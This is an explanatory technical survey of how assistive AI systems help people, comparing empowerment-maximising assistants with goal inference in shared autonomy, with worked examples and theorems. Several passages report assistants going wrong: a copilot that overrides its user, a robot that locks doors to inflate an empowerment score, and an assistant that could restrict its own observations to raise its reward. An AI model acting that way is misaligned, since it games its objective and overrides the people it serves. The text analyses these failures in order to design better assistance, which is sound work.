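Du and colleagues turned the proposal into a training method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), and tried it with people. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c_emp · E_human.

R_original is the part of the reward that does not depend on the person's goal, such as a penalty for collisions. E_human is an estimate of the person's empowerment in their present state, and c_emp is its weight. Because the assistant maximises reward over time, it will make a move with no immediate gain, such as going round to the far side of a block, if that leads to a state where the person can do more.

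The weight on empowerment, c_emp, needs to be set carefully. In a moon-landing game that Du and colleagues used, a copilot with too high a c_emp overrode the player and hovered, which kept the craft easy to control but meant it never landed.

For a small grid, the assistant estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 runs, counting the distinct end states and taking the logarithm. The end state includes the positions of both the person and the blocks. Including the blocks doesn't change the count if only the person moves in the simulated runs, because the blocks are too heavy for the person to move.

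The method adapts one that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) introduced in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. If a random sequence reaches a state with probability p, then m samples will include that state at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. On the open grid, each of the four farthest cells has a probability of 1 in 25, so 25 samples find a given one 64 per cent of the time and 100 samples find it 98 per cent of the time. The estimate can only be too low, and the error grows with the horizon. A random sequence reaches a cell five steps away in a straight line with probability 1 in 3,125, so even 1,000 samples would find it only about 27 per cent of the time. Sampling tends to miss the places that a person could reach only by a deliberate series of moves.

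### The cost of an exact answer

When actions have uncertain effects, the standard way to compute channel capacity is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence it then computes how far the distribution of results after that sequence differs from the average distribution of results:

d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)],

summed over the possible final states s′. It multiplies the probability of each sequence by exp(d(a)), rescales so that the probabilities add up to one, and repeats until they settle. Sequences with distinctive results gain probability, and sequences whose results resemble everything else lose it. The average of d(a) under the final probabilities is the empowerment.

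To compute empowerment for a single state, the algorithm has to go through every possible action sequence in every iteration. With five actions there are 25 sequences of two steps, 3,125 of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps. Positions and speeds that vary continuously make the calculation harder, because the sum over final states becomes an integral that a program can only approximate by sampling. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) judged that the calculation takes too much computation for a robot to carry out while it works. Using empowerment as a reward means calculating it repeatedly. Du and colleagues trained their first copilots for 500 rounds of up to 1,000 steps, which could have required half a million such calculations.

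### The variance proxy

Counting end states takes little compute, but it fails when positions are continuous, because no two runs end in exactly the same place and the count equals the number of runs. Du and colleagues replaced it with a proxy for empowerment that is also quick to compute. From the present state, the program simulates a few random sequences of actions (ten in the moon-landing game) and computes the variance of the final positions. The variance is high when the person's actions can lead to positions that are far apart.

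Du and colleagues assume that the noise is the same size everywhere and that the effects of actions are large compared with the noise. Both assumptions are necessary because variance includes spread from any cause, whereas empowerment subtracts the spread that the person's actions do not explain.

Suppose a person steers a small boat along a line. In a sheltered bay, random steering contributes a variance of 4 to the boat's final position, and the wind contributes 0.1. On open water, steering contributes 1 and the wind contributes 9. The proxy, total variance, is 4.1 in the bay and 10 on open water, so it ranks open water higher. But if both kinds of spread follow a bell curve, the final position carries ½ log₂(1 + 4/0.1) = 2.68 bits about the steering in the bay and only ½ log₂(1 + 1/9) = 0.08 bits on open water. An assistant trained on the proxy would therefore move the boat to open water,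 where the person's steering has less influence on where it ends up.

Variance can also mislead when there is no noise, because it measures how far apart the reachable states are, not how many there are. Someone who can reach only two spots ten metres apart has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. Someone who can reach four spots in a row, one metre apart, has 2 bits and a variance of 1.25. The proxy therefore also assumes that the reachable states fill the space between them in much the same way from one situation to the next. This assumption is reasonable for a craft drifting through empty space, but less so in a building with doors.

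Du and colleagues checked the proxy against the known empowerment of a pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum was upright. They left a rigorous study of the proxy to future work.

### Learning influence from experience

Simulated runs need a simulator, and both counting and variance become unreliable when the state is as complicated as a camera image. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid simulation by learning from recorded runs how much the person's actions matter. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), also changes the target. Instead of the most information that the person's actions could carry, it estimates how much they do carry, given how the person and the assistant currently behave. Myers and colleagues call this quantity effective empowerment:

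E_eff = E [ Σ γᵗ I(a_H ; s⁺ | s_t) ].

Here a_H is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead s⁺ lies on average, which is about ten steps at the value of 0.9 they used. The sum covers the whole interaction, so the assistant can increase it with actions that give the person more influence later.

To estimate the mutual information, the method trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation:

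- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the present state together with the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) represents the same situation without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The training is contrastive, which means that the networks learn to tell true pairs from false ones. The program draws a batch of, say, 100 moments from the recorded runs, each with a state that came later in the same run. For moment i, with x_i = φ and y_i = ψ, it raises

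log [ exp(x_i · y_i) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j) ],

where x · y means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The value is high when moment i matches its own later state much better than it matches the other 99. A second term does the same from the side of the later states, and the program trains φ′ against ψ in the same way.

After enough training, φ · ψ equals the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is after this situation and both actions than it is in general, plus a constant. The product φ′ · ψ gives the same comparison without knowledge of the person's action. Subtracting one from the other cancels the general likelihood and leaves the assistant's reward:

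r = (φ − φ′)ᵀψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ] + constant.

The superscript T is another way to write the same product. The constant is the same for every action, so it does not affect which behaviour scores best.

The person at the fork now has a reliable wheelchair and is equally likely to turn left or right. If they turn right and are later in the right-hand room, the probability of that outcome was 1 if we know their turn and ½ if we don't. The reward is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, which is 1 bit. If the assistant has left both doors shut, the person stays in the corridor whichever way they turn, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The reward is also zero if the assistant carries them into the right-hand room regardless of their turn, even if they wanted to go there.

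Training repeats three steps. The program records the assistant and the person acting together, updates the three networks, and then improves the assistant by reinforcement learning, with r as the reward. The assistant needed to look ahead to do well, since one that always took the action with the best immediate score did far worse on a grid with blocks. Myers and colleagues also tested the method in a cooperative kitchen game, but only with simulated people.

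*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to language models that complete a person's text or code. When the next part of the code is predictable, typing it conveys almost no information about what the person wants. The assistant therefore learns to write the longest continuation whose overall probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold, and to leave the rest to the person. With a threshold of one half, the assistant would decide at most 1 bit of information for the person. The training examples come from recorded text, so nobody has to work with a partly trained assistant.

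### What a person could do and what they do

AvE aims to increase the maximum influence the person's actions could have, while ESR aims to increase the influence their actual behaviour has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the influence of actual behaviour can never exceed empowerment when both refer to the same actions, outcomes and horizon, because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including the way the person actually chooses.

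Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ widely. At the fork, with both doors open, empowerment is 1 bit whoever is in the wheelchair. Effective empowerment is 1 bit if the person turns each way half the time, 0.47 bits if they turn left nine times out of ten, and zero if they always turn left. An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore hold open a door that the person never uses, while one that maximises effective empowerment gains nothing by doing so. Maximising effective empowerment looks more sensible for everyday help, but worse for an emergency exit, which is rarely used but matters a great deal when somebody needs it.

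A person who acts purposefully can have effective empowerment above zero only because the state does not include their goal. Someone who knows they want the left-hand room is certain to turn left, and a certain action carries no information. But the person wants different rooms in different runs, so the assistant is uncertain which way they will turn at the fork, and the later state reflects that turn. If a person always had the same goal and pursued it perfectly, their effective empowerment would be zero and the assistant would have no reason to help them.

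Later writers sometimes confuse effective empowerment with empowerment in the original sense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in separate locked rooms, and gives the one with a key the higher value even if it chooses not to leave. Under Myers and colleagues' formula, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing, so the example illustrates the original sense instead.

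The choice of empowerment measure also affects what researchers can prove. Myers and colleagues chose effective empowerment partly because they only had data on how people currently behave. Under strong assumptions, they could show that it sets a lower limit on how well a person does at their own goals.

### What the assistant still has to know

An assistant that increases a person's empowerment still depends on its designer's judgement, even though it isn't given a goal. It needs several things that someone must supply or it must learn.

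The assistant must know who the person is and which actions are theirs. In shared autonomy, the joystick supplies the person's actions, but the machine also responds to the copilot, so AvE measures the combined influence of the two. When the person moves about freely, the assistant has to recognise their actions by observing them, which Myers and colleagues list among the main limits of their method. Someone also has to decide whose actions count, because *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* finds that helping one user can reduce what a bystander can do.

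Empowerment replaces the goal set with a state space, meaning everything that can count as an outcome. On the grid, the state space was the person's position, and adding a pushable box changed the empowerment values a great deal. ESR also assumes that the person and the assistant share the same state space. Myers and colleagues warn that if the assistant can restrict its own observations, it may learn to increase its reward that way instead of by helping.

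The horizon is the third requirement, and Salge and Polani call it the central free parameter. If it is too short, the assistant ignores anything more than a few steps away, like the laser that the person has not yet come near. If it is too long, the differences in empowerment between states disappear. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment in a maze of 100 cells, and with ten steps it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits depending on the starting cell. With enough steps, the person can reach every cell from anywhere, so empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere. The same thing happens to the person trapped in the corner by two blocks, if the grid has 49 cells. Over a long horizon, clearing one block lets them reach all 47 free cells. Clearing the other then adds no empowerment, even if it would halve the walk to the place they want to go. Hindsight optimization would count those saved steps in its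 cost-to-go.

Finally, the assistant needs either a model of how the world responds to actions or experience of working with the person. The random runs in AvE need a simulator, which is easy to build for a grid or a game but hard to build for a kitchen. ESR needs no simulator, but its assistant learns by trial and error, so the person gets poor help while it trains.

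## How goal inference fails: large, incomplete and wrongly modelled goal sets

Goal inference needs a set of possible goals and a model of the user, but it does not need simulated random runs or a period of poor help while the assistant learns. It can fail if the set is too large, if the set leaves out the true goal, or if the person does not behave as the model predicts.

### How many moves it takes to single out a goal

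Suppose a person on a five-by-five grid wants to reach one cell, and the assistant considers all 25 cells equally likely. Identifying the goal takes log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. At each step the person can move in four directions or stay put, so one action gives at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The assistant must therefore see at least two actions, and two are enough only if each one splits the remaining goals into five equal groups.

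Ordinary walking is much less informative than that. If the person starts in the centre, always moves closer to the goal and chooses at random between equally good moves, their first move gives only 1.52 bits of information about the goal. The farthest cell is four steps away, so by the time the assistant has identified the goal, there may be little left to help with.

A trapped person's actions may give a robot no information about their goal. In the grid simulation by Du and colleagues, heavy blocks hem a simulated person in, and the robot can move a block to an adjacent free cell. If the robot is unsure of the goal, it sometimes puts a block on top of it. With the goal blocked, the person walks to the neighbouring cell and waits there. This gives the robot no new evidence to correct its mistake, so it leaves the block in place until the run times out.

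The number of goals is a poor guide to the difficulty, though. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps to build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so identifying the right one would take about 1,329 bits of information if all were equally likely. But houses have a regular structure, so the assistant can infer a lot from what the person builds, and it can do some jobs, such as digging the foundation, while knowing very little about the plan. The amount of information needed limits how soon an assistant can identify the goal, but this matters less if it can help before then. A large goal set does most harm when the right action depends on the exact goal and a wrong action is hard to undo, as with the block on the goal.

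### Goals that look alike and outcomes that look alike

Even an observer who watches the whole interaction may be left unsure of the goal, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this uncertainty has exactly two parts. They group together all the goals for which the person would act identically in every situation that could arise, and call each group a behaviour class, Z. Then

H(G | path) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | path),

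where G is the goal and the path is the sequence of states that the observer sees. They call the first term aliasing, which is uncertainty between goals that produce the same behaviour. The second is ambiguity, which is uncertainty between behaviours that produce the same outcome.

The powered wheelchair at the fork turns the wrong way a quarter of the time. Suppose the person has four equally likely goals: the bed and the desk in the left-hand room, and the sofa and the television in the right-hand room. Of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal, 1 bit is aliasing, because the two goals in each room call for the same turn. The room the wheelchair enters gives 0.19 bits of information about the intended turn, and the other 0.81 bits are ambiguity.

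Repairing the steering would remove the ambiguity, and so would reading the joystick instead of watching where the wheelchair goes. Neither would help with the aliasing, which lasts until the person is inside the room and heads for the bed or the desk. If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, an observer can learn at most 1 of the 6.64 bits needed to identify the goal, however well the person carries out those behaviours.

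Aliasing is often harmless. Opening the left-hand door helps someone who wants the bed as much as someone who wants the desk. Aliasing causes trouble when two goals call for different help before the person's behaviour distinguishes them. For instance, a robot may have to put a block down on one of two cells before the person's path shows which cell they want.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also measured ambiguity and aliasing in 50,000 randomly generated situations. In each, a person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities, and the goal was one of those outcomes. Of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, the outcome revealed 0.50 on average, while ambiguity accounted for 1.69 and aliasing for 0.14. These proportions depend heavily on the set-up, in which every action is unreliable and there are more actions than goals. A two-axis joystick and a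 table full of objects would probably produce much more aliasing.

### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule shares all the probability among the listed goals, even if none of them is right. Suppose the goal set contains only a strawberry and a carrot, and the person wants the napkin next to the strawberry. The user model gives each of the person's actions a probability of 0.3 if they want the strawberry, 0.1 if they want the carrot and 0.6 if they want the napkin. All the goals start out equally likely, and the assistant sees five actions.

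| Goal | Probability of each action | Probability of all five | Belief without the napkin on the list | Belief with the napkin on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 0.3 | 0.00243 | 99.6% | 3.0% |
| Carrot | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Napkin | 0.6 | 0.07776 | – | 97.0% |

The napkin explains the five actions 32 times better than the strawberry does, but the assistant is almost certain that the person wants the strawberry. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one discards the fact that both were tiny. More evidence makes the error worse. After ten such actions, the assistant is 99.998 per cent sure of the strawberry, although the napkin explains them 1,024 times better.

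Averaging over goals gives no protection, because the strawberry gets nearly all the weight. Methods that give the robot more control as uncertainty falls also do badly. Genua and colleagues assume that the operator's goal is in the set, and their formula would give the operator less than 4 per cent of the control weight when one of two goals has a probability of 99.6 per cent.

Zurek and colleagues produced this failure with a simulated robot arm. They moved the arm along the best path to a goal missing from the list and computed what various assistants would have done. The inferred probability of one of the two listed goals soon reached 1, so a rule that set the robot's share of control by that probability left the user with no control. A rule based on distance was less drastic but still pulled the arm towards a listed goal when the path passed close to it.

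Repeating the task does not help either. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a person who steers a wheelchair-mounted arm towards a refrigerator door, which is not among the robot's known tasks. The robot treats the movement as a mistake and guides the arm towards one of its known tasks, and it will do the same when the person tries again the next day.

Listing more goals helps only partly, because many goals lie on a continuum. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, give the examples of where to put an object down and how large a bite to cut. Cameras can save a designer from listing objects by hand. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) presents a system that uses computer vision to find the possible targets on a table, and *GUIDER* (2026) assigns probabilities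 to the grasps that the arm could make. Such lists cover things to pick up but not tasks such as pouring from a cup. According to *GRAIL* (2026), most research on recognising goals from behaviour still assumes a closed, known set of goals, and GRAIL's own method does the same.

### People who do not act as the model expects

Most user models treat mistakes as random, so a consistent bias can mislead them. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.75 to a push towards the wanted side. A person wants a bite on the left, but their hand drifts, and six in ten of their pushes go to the right. Each push to the right triples the odds of a right-hand bite, and each push to the left divides them by three. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the wrong side are 9 to 1 after ten pushes and 59,049 to 1 after fifty. If the errors were random and occurred at the rate the model assumes, correct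 pushes would outweigh them over time.

People also change their minds, and their new actions then have to outweigh all their earlier ones. After twenty actions that each favoured the strawberry over the carrot by 3 to 1, it takes twenty opposite actions to bring the belief back to even. Fu and colleagues deal with this by capping the belief in any goal at 95 per cent. The odds then never exceed 19 to 1, so three opposite actions reverse them, however long the person had been heading for the strawberry.

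It is hard to tell a change of mind from a slip. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that filtering out noise also suppresses genuine changes of intent. Some controllers return control to the user once the user's command differs from the predicted one by more than a set threshold. Song and colleagues object that a command beyond the threshold may still be noise, and that the threshold has no theoretical basis. Their controller instead combines a prediction learned from the user's past behaviour with an estimate of the interface's noise.

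Bowman and Zhang (2025), in *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm*, look for changes of goal in the operator's hand movements. They model the hand as drawn steadily towards a goal, with small continuous noise and occasional jumps. To separate the jumps from the noise, they average the fourth and sixth powers of the movements, because a few large movements dominate these averages. An outlier test then picks out the most extreme jumps as likely changes of goal. If the hand settles somewhere, the program treats that place as a goal, even if nobody listed it.

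The researchers tested the method by playing back 600 recorded movements from 25 operators, so the operators could not react to its inferences. They still call recognising a new goal an open problem, partly because an operator who makes a large movement may only be backing off to try again. An operator who pauses to think could also be mistaken for one who has reached a goal.

Some people change their goal because of the robot. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) had 51 people clear two bottles from a table with a joystick-controlled arm. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then programmed the robot to treat the other one as better. Sixteen people worked with a robot that tried to lead them to the other bottle but followed their choice if they insisted. Twelve of them switched in at least one of three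 trials, and nine did so in the last. With a robot that only inferred and followed the person's goal, 2 people out of 17 switched. The experimenters had told both groups that the robot had a mind of its own. This may have made people more willing to give way, but it cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore add a step to Bayes' rule. Before the assistant uses the person's next input, it moves some of the probability of every other goal to the goal that the robot seems to be heading for. The amount depends on an estimate of how readily this person adapts. Suppose the left-hand bottle has a probability of 99.6 per cent, the robot is clearly heading right, and the person has a 25 per cent chance of switching at each step. The extra step lowers the left-hand bottle's probability to about 75 per cent. One push to the right, which favours the right-hand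 bottle by 3 to 1, then makes the two bottles about equally likely. Without the extra step, this would take five pushes.

The drawback is that the robot's own motion counts as evidence again. If the person pushes only forward, which fits both bottles equally well, the estimated probability of the right-hand bottle rises from under 1 per cent to 68 per cent in four steps. That estimate is correct if the person is following the robot, but wrong if they have not noticed where it is going. Estimating each person's willingness to adapt reduces this error but requires further inputs. The model also takes a lot of computation, and Javdani and colleagues, who assume a fixed goal, consider it intractable for continuous movement.

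Newer work still makes these assumptions. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot chooses actions that make people reveal their goals, but the method assumes that people always act rationally, make no mistakes and keep to one task.

### Checking whether any goal fits

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses about a person's goal but doesn't test whether any of them is correct. One way to repair goal inference is to have the robot consider this too, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*.

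They studied people who push a robot arm to correct it while it carries a cup. Suppose the robot knows that people may care about the cup's distance from the table, but not about its distance from their bodies. Someone pushes the arm away from themselves, and the arm dips a little on the way. An ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table. To check this, Bobu and colleagues compute u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compare it with the actual push u:

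β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and β measures how well the known features explain the push. Suppose there are two dimensions and the person pushes 5 units sideways and 1 unit down. Pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so β = 2/(2 × (26 − 1)) = 0.04. If the push had been 1 unit sideways and 5 down, β would be 2/(2 × (26 − 25)) = 1. The robot uses β to estimate how likely it is that the push concerned a feature in its model, and learns more from the push when that probability is higher.

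In tests with recorded pushes from 12 people, β was close to zero when the program did not know about the feature the person was correcting, and significantly higher when it did. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot without the check would have learned something the person did not mean to teach it.

Zurek and colleagues adapted the idea to joystick assistance. For each goal they compute

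β(G) = tk / (2d(G)),

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions of the robot's command and d(G) is the detour from the predict-then-blend method, the extra cost of the path so far if G is the goal. They also add a constant to d(G), which keeps β finite when there is no detour. The person's share of control is 1/β for the likeliest goal, up to a maximum of 1. With k = 2 and ten time steps, a detour of 1 gives β = 10 and leaves the person 10 per cent of the control. A detour of 20 gives β = 0.5, so the person has full control.

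Unlike belief, β(G) doesn't depend on how G compares with the other goals, so a goal that explains the person's actions badly doesn't get a high β just because the others explain them worse. On the path where belief in a listed goal went to 1, β stayed low for both listed goals, and the person would have kept full control.

Eleven people then tried the method on a simulated arm that they steered with a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the method did as well as blending by distance. For two tasks that were missing from the list, detecting the missing goal let people make smaller errors and press fewer keys than with blending, but they did only about as well as with direct teleoperation.

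The main difficulty is that a clumsy person pursuing a listed goal can look the same as a precise person pursuing an unlisted one. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their method could mistake an operator with extremely noisy input for someone doing something new. This is a problem for assistive robots because the method could hand control back to someone with a severe tremor just when they most need help.

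Adding goals to an incomplete list increases the risk of the opposite error, mistaking a missing goal for noise. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that when a robot can represent many objectives, one of them will usually explain the latest input fairly well, so a missing objective looks like slight noise. The robot then needs much more input to show that no single objective explains all of it.

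If no goal in the robot's set explains the person's input, what the robot should do depends on who controls the movement. When the person is steering, the robot should leave control to them. For robots that carry out a task themselves, Bobu and colleagues suggest that they could stop and ask, or ignore a push they cannot explain and carry on.

### Adding "none of these"

A simpler remedy would be to add "none of these" to the list as one more goal, under which every action is equally likely, so that each of five possible actions would have a probability of 0.2. In the napkin example, though, the belief after five actions would be 88 per cent for the strawberry and only 12 per cent for "none of these", because the napkin is next to the strawberry and movements towards it fit the strawberry better than chance. "None of these" becomes the most likely goal only when the person's behaviour looks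 worse than random for every listed goal.

A more revealing test compares the observed actions with what a person who wanted the strawberry would typically do. If the user model gives such a person's best action a probability of 0.6, five best actions in a row have a probability of 0.078, or 1 in 13. The five observed actions have a probability of 0.0024, or 1 in 412. That gap is evidence that the person doesn't want the strawberry, even if no other goal on the list fits better.

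Fu and colleagues' robot compares the person's input with the movement that each listed goal would call for, and gives no help if the input points more than 90 degrees away from all of them. It then uses the rejection when drawing up its next list of goals. This rule takes little computation and needs no estimate of the person's skill, but it misses an unlisted goal close to a listed one, such as a napkin next to a strawberry. The rule also stops working if the goals surround the gripper. On a flat table, with three goals evenly spaced around the gripper, every possible push is within 60 degrees of one of them. Fu and colleagues also limit the harm from wrong guesses by giving the robot only a tenth of the control, and only when its belief in a goal exceeds 80 per cent.

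### Learning the missing goal

An assistant that detects a missing goal can try to learn it. In the method by Zurek and colleagues, a low β for every listed goal prompts a request for demonstrations. People gave five for each new task, and the program fitted a cost function to them by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for costs that would make the demonstrated movements nearly optimal. The new cost function then joins the list of goals. Because it is a cost and not a location, it can represent a skill such as pouring. Once the new goals were learned, people needed fewer key presses on both tasks than they did without help.

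Jonnavittula and colleagues avoid both the list and the separate teaching phase. Their robot records every interaction and trains a network to compress the person's recent movements into a short code for the task. A second network learns to imitate what the person did in similar interactions. A third, the discriminator, estimates whether the present interaction resembles earlier ones, and this estimate sets the robot's share of control. The person opens the refrigerator unaided the first few times, and then the robot begins to help. Jonnavittula and colleagues prove that the distance between the arm and the person's goal stays within a limit that depends on how variable the person's inputs are and how closely the task resembles earlier ones.

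Aliasing affects this method too. If a new task, such as reaching for a jar beside the refrigerator door, begins like a familiar one, the discriminator can't detect the difference, and so won't hand back control, until the two movements diverge. The method also depends on repetition, so it can't help with a task that the person does only once.

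## What has been proved about empowerment and people's goals

An assistant that increases a person's empowerment works without a list of possible goals, so it cannot leave out the person's actual goal. But empowerment is influence over the future, which is only useful to the person if it helps them get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a theorem that connects this influence to getting what one wants, which Myers and colleagues believe is the first of its kind.

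### A lower limit on the average reward

A reward function gives every state a number for how much a person likes being in it. Suppose the person might have any of a great many reward functions. Let J be the reward they can expect, averaged over all of these functions and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is that

√E_eff ≤ (β/e) · J.

The average reward J is at least (e/β)·√E_eff, where E_eff is the effective empowerment in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats), β measures how reliably the person picks the better of two actions, and e is 2.718. For a person with β = 10, the average reward is at least 0.23 if the effective empowerment is 1 bit, and at least 0.45 if it is 4 bits.

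The proof depends on assumptions about the person, their possible rewards and the world. The person is assumed to follow an exponential user model, of the kind often used in goal inference, in which β multiplies the reward that each action leads to. Only the proof depends on this model, and the assistant doesn't need to know β or the reward function.

The theorem assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely, and that the person can reach every state, given enough time. It also requires γ, which sets how far ahead the measure looks, to be close to 1, but does not specify how close.

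The argument starts from how much an observer can learn about the distant future from a single action. If nothing in the world is permanent, the direct effect of turning left today wears off, and a thousand steps later the person is as likely to be in any given place as if they had turned right. But the turn is also evidence of what the person wants, which still affects where they go. In the long run, the person's influence therefore cannot exceed the information their actions give about their reward function.

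The rest of the proof limits that information. A person who acts as the model assumes departs from random behaviour only if some actions are better for them than others. With k options whose values lie between 0 and 1, the entropy of their choice is at most (β/e)² below its maximum of log k. Informative actions therefore indicate that the person has something to gain by choosing well. The assistant never infers a goal, but the proof depends on how much the person's actions reveal about what they want, which is the same quantity that goal inference uses.

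The guarantee gets weaker as β rises, that is, as people choose more carefully. At β = 20, 1 bit guarantees only 0.11. This is because a careful person almost always picks the better option, even when it is only slightly better, so their actions can carry a lot of information when little reward is at stake.

### What an average leaves out

The theorem gives a lower bound on the average reward, so raising that bound does not guarantee a higher reward. For example, an assistant could raise the bound from 0.23 to 0.45 while the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

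An average success rate can also be high when one person has no chance of reaching their goal. Suppose people are equally likely to want each of four rooms. In one arrangement of the doors, everyone reaches their room 60 per cent of the time. In another, three rooms are always open and the fourth is always shut. The second arrangement has the higher average, 75 per cent, but someone who wants the fourth room never gets in.

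When there are many states, the even spread of rewards also gives little weight to people who want one particular thing. With three states, three quarters of the possible reward functions put more than half of the reward on a single state. With ten states, only 2 per cent do, and the share roughly halves with each state added after that. Most of the reward functions in the average then describe people who like many states a little.

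The requirement that every state be reachable also rules out many situations. Myers and colleagues require only that the person can reach every state from the starting point, but the proof needs the effects of each action to wear off, which excludes actions that can't be undone, such as eating a strawberry.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested the link between effective empowerment and average reward in AI systems that act through text. They estimated how much the systems' own actions influenced the future in two text-based games, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and then in web browsing and tool use. Effective empowerment was correlated with average performance. In both games the program drew each goal at random, from all the free squares in the grid or all 81 arrangements of the disks, so goals were spread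 about as evenly as the theorem requires. No assistant was involved, so the results do not show that raising someone's effective empowerment makes them more successful.

### Four measures in a fixed order

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take a different approach. They assume a set of N equally likely goals, which can be far smaller than the set of states, and compare four quantities measured in bits:

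floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Empowerment here covers the person's whole path. Realised influence, which is closely related to effective empowerment, is the information that the person's actual behaviour carries about that path, so it too cannot exceed empowerment.

Goal revelation is the information that the path gives about the person's goal. It cannot exceed realised influence, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does.

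The floor depends on how often people get what they want. Suppose an observer watches the path and guesses that the person's goal is whichever goal they attained. If people usually succeed, this guess is usually right, so the path must contain a certain amount of information about the goal. If c is the average chance of success, and no path attains two goals at once, goal revelation is at least

c·log₂(Nc) + (1 − c)·log₂(N(1 − c)/(N − 1)).

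With four goals, a 50 per cent chance of success guarantees at least 0.21 bits, a 90 per cent chance guarantees at least 1.37 bits, and certain success guarantees the full 2 bits. At 25 per cent, which is no better than chance, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

Sometimes all four quantities are equal. In the powered wheelchair that turns the wrong way a quarter of the time, a person who wants one of the two rooms reaches it 75 per cent of the time, and each quantity is 0.19 bits. Repairing the steering raises each to 1 bit. In this case, an assistant could maximise any of them and do the same good.

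If people attain their goals, the other three quantities are guaranteed to be high, but any of those three can be high when nobody attains a goal.

### A board of switches that nobody wants

To prove this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build a case in which maximising empowerment is the wrong choice. A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms, and their goal is to be in one of the rooms. There is also a board with seven switches that do nothing except change position. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait. In one of the robot's two modes, the switches work and the doors are locked. In the other, the doors work and the switches are stuck.

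In the switch mode, each step either moves one of the seven switches or does nothing, so it has eight distinguishable results. Three steps give 8³ = 512 different paths, so empowerment is 9 bits. In the door mode, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

| Robot's mode | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
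|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors locked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors work, switches stuck | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximises empowerment therefore locks the doors. The gap grows without limit as the designers add switches or steps, but with three steps, two switches are enough, because they give 27 paths against 13.

The result also holds under the original definition of empowerment, which counts only final states, not paths. After three steps, the board can be in 64 positions (6 bits), while the door mode has five possible final states (2.32 bits).

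A designer could leave the switches out of the state, but would have to know that nobody cares about them, which is knowledge about people's goals. Real surroundings also contain far more detail than people care about. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, we care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is.

The example also doesn't contradict the theorem of Myers and colleagues. Their even spread of rewards includes every position of the switches, so most of the people it averages over do care about the board. The example also breaks their assumption about the world, because nobody can leave a room after entering it.

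### Measuring what the person actually does

Empowerment fails on the switch board, but realised influence does not necessarily fail. In the switch mode, someone who wants a room keeps trying its locked door, so nothing changes and their realised influence is zero. In the door mode, they enter whichever of the four rooms they want, so their realised influence is 2 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not say which mode an assistant would choose if it maximised realised influence, but their figures imply that it would unlock the doors. If so, their argument against empowerment does not apply unchanged to methods based on effective empowerment, such as that of Myers and colleagues.

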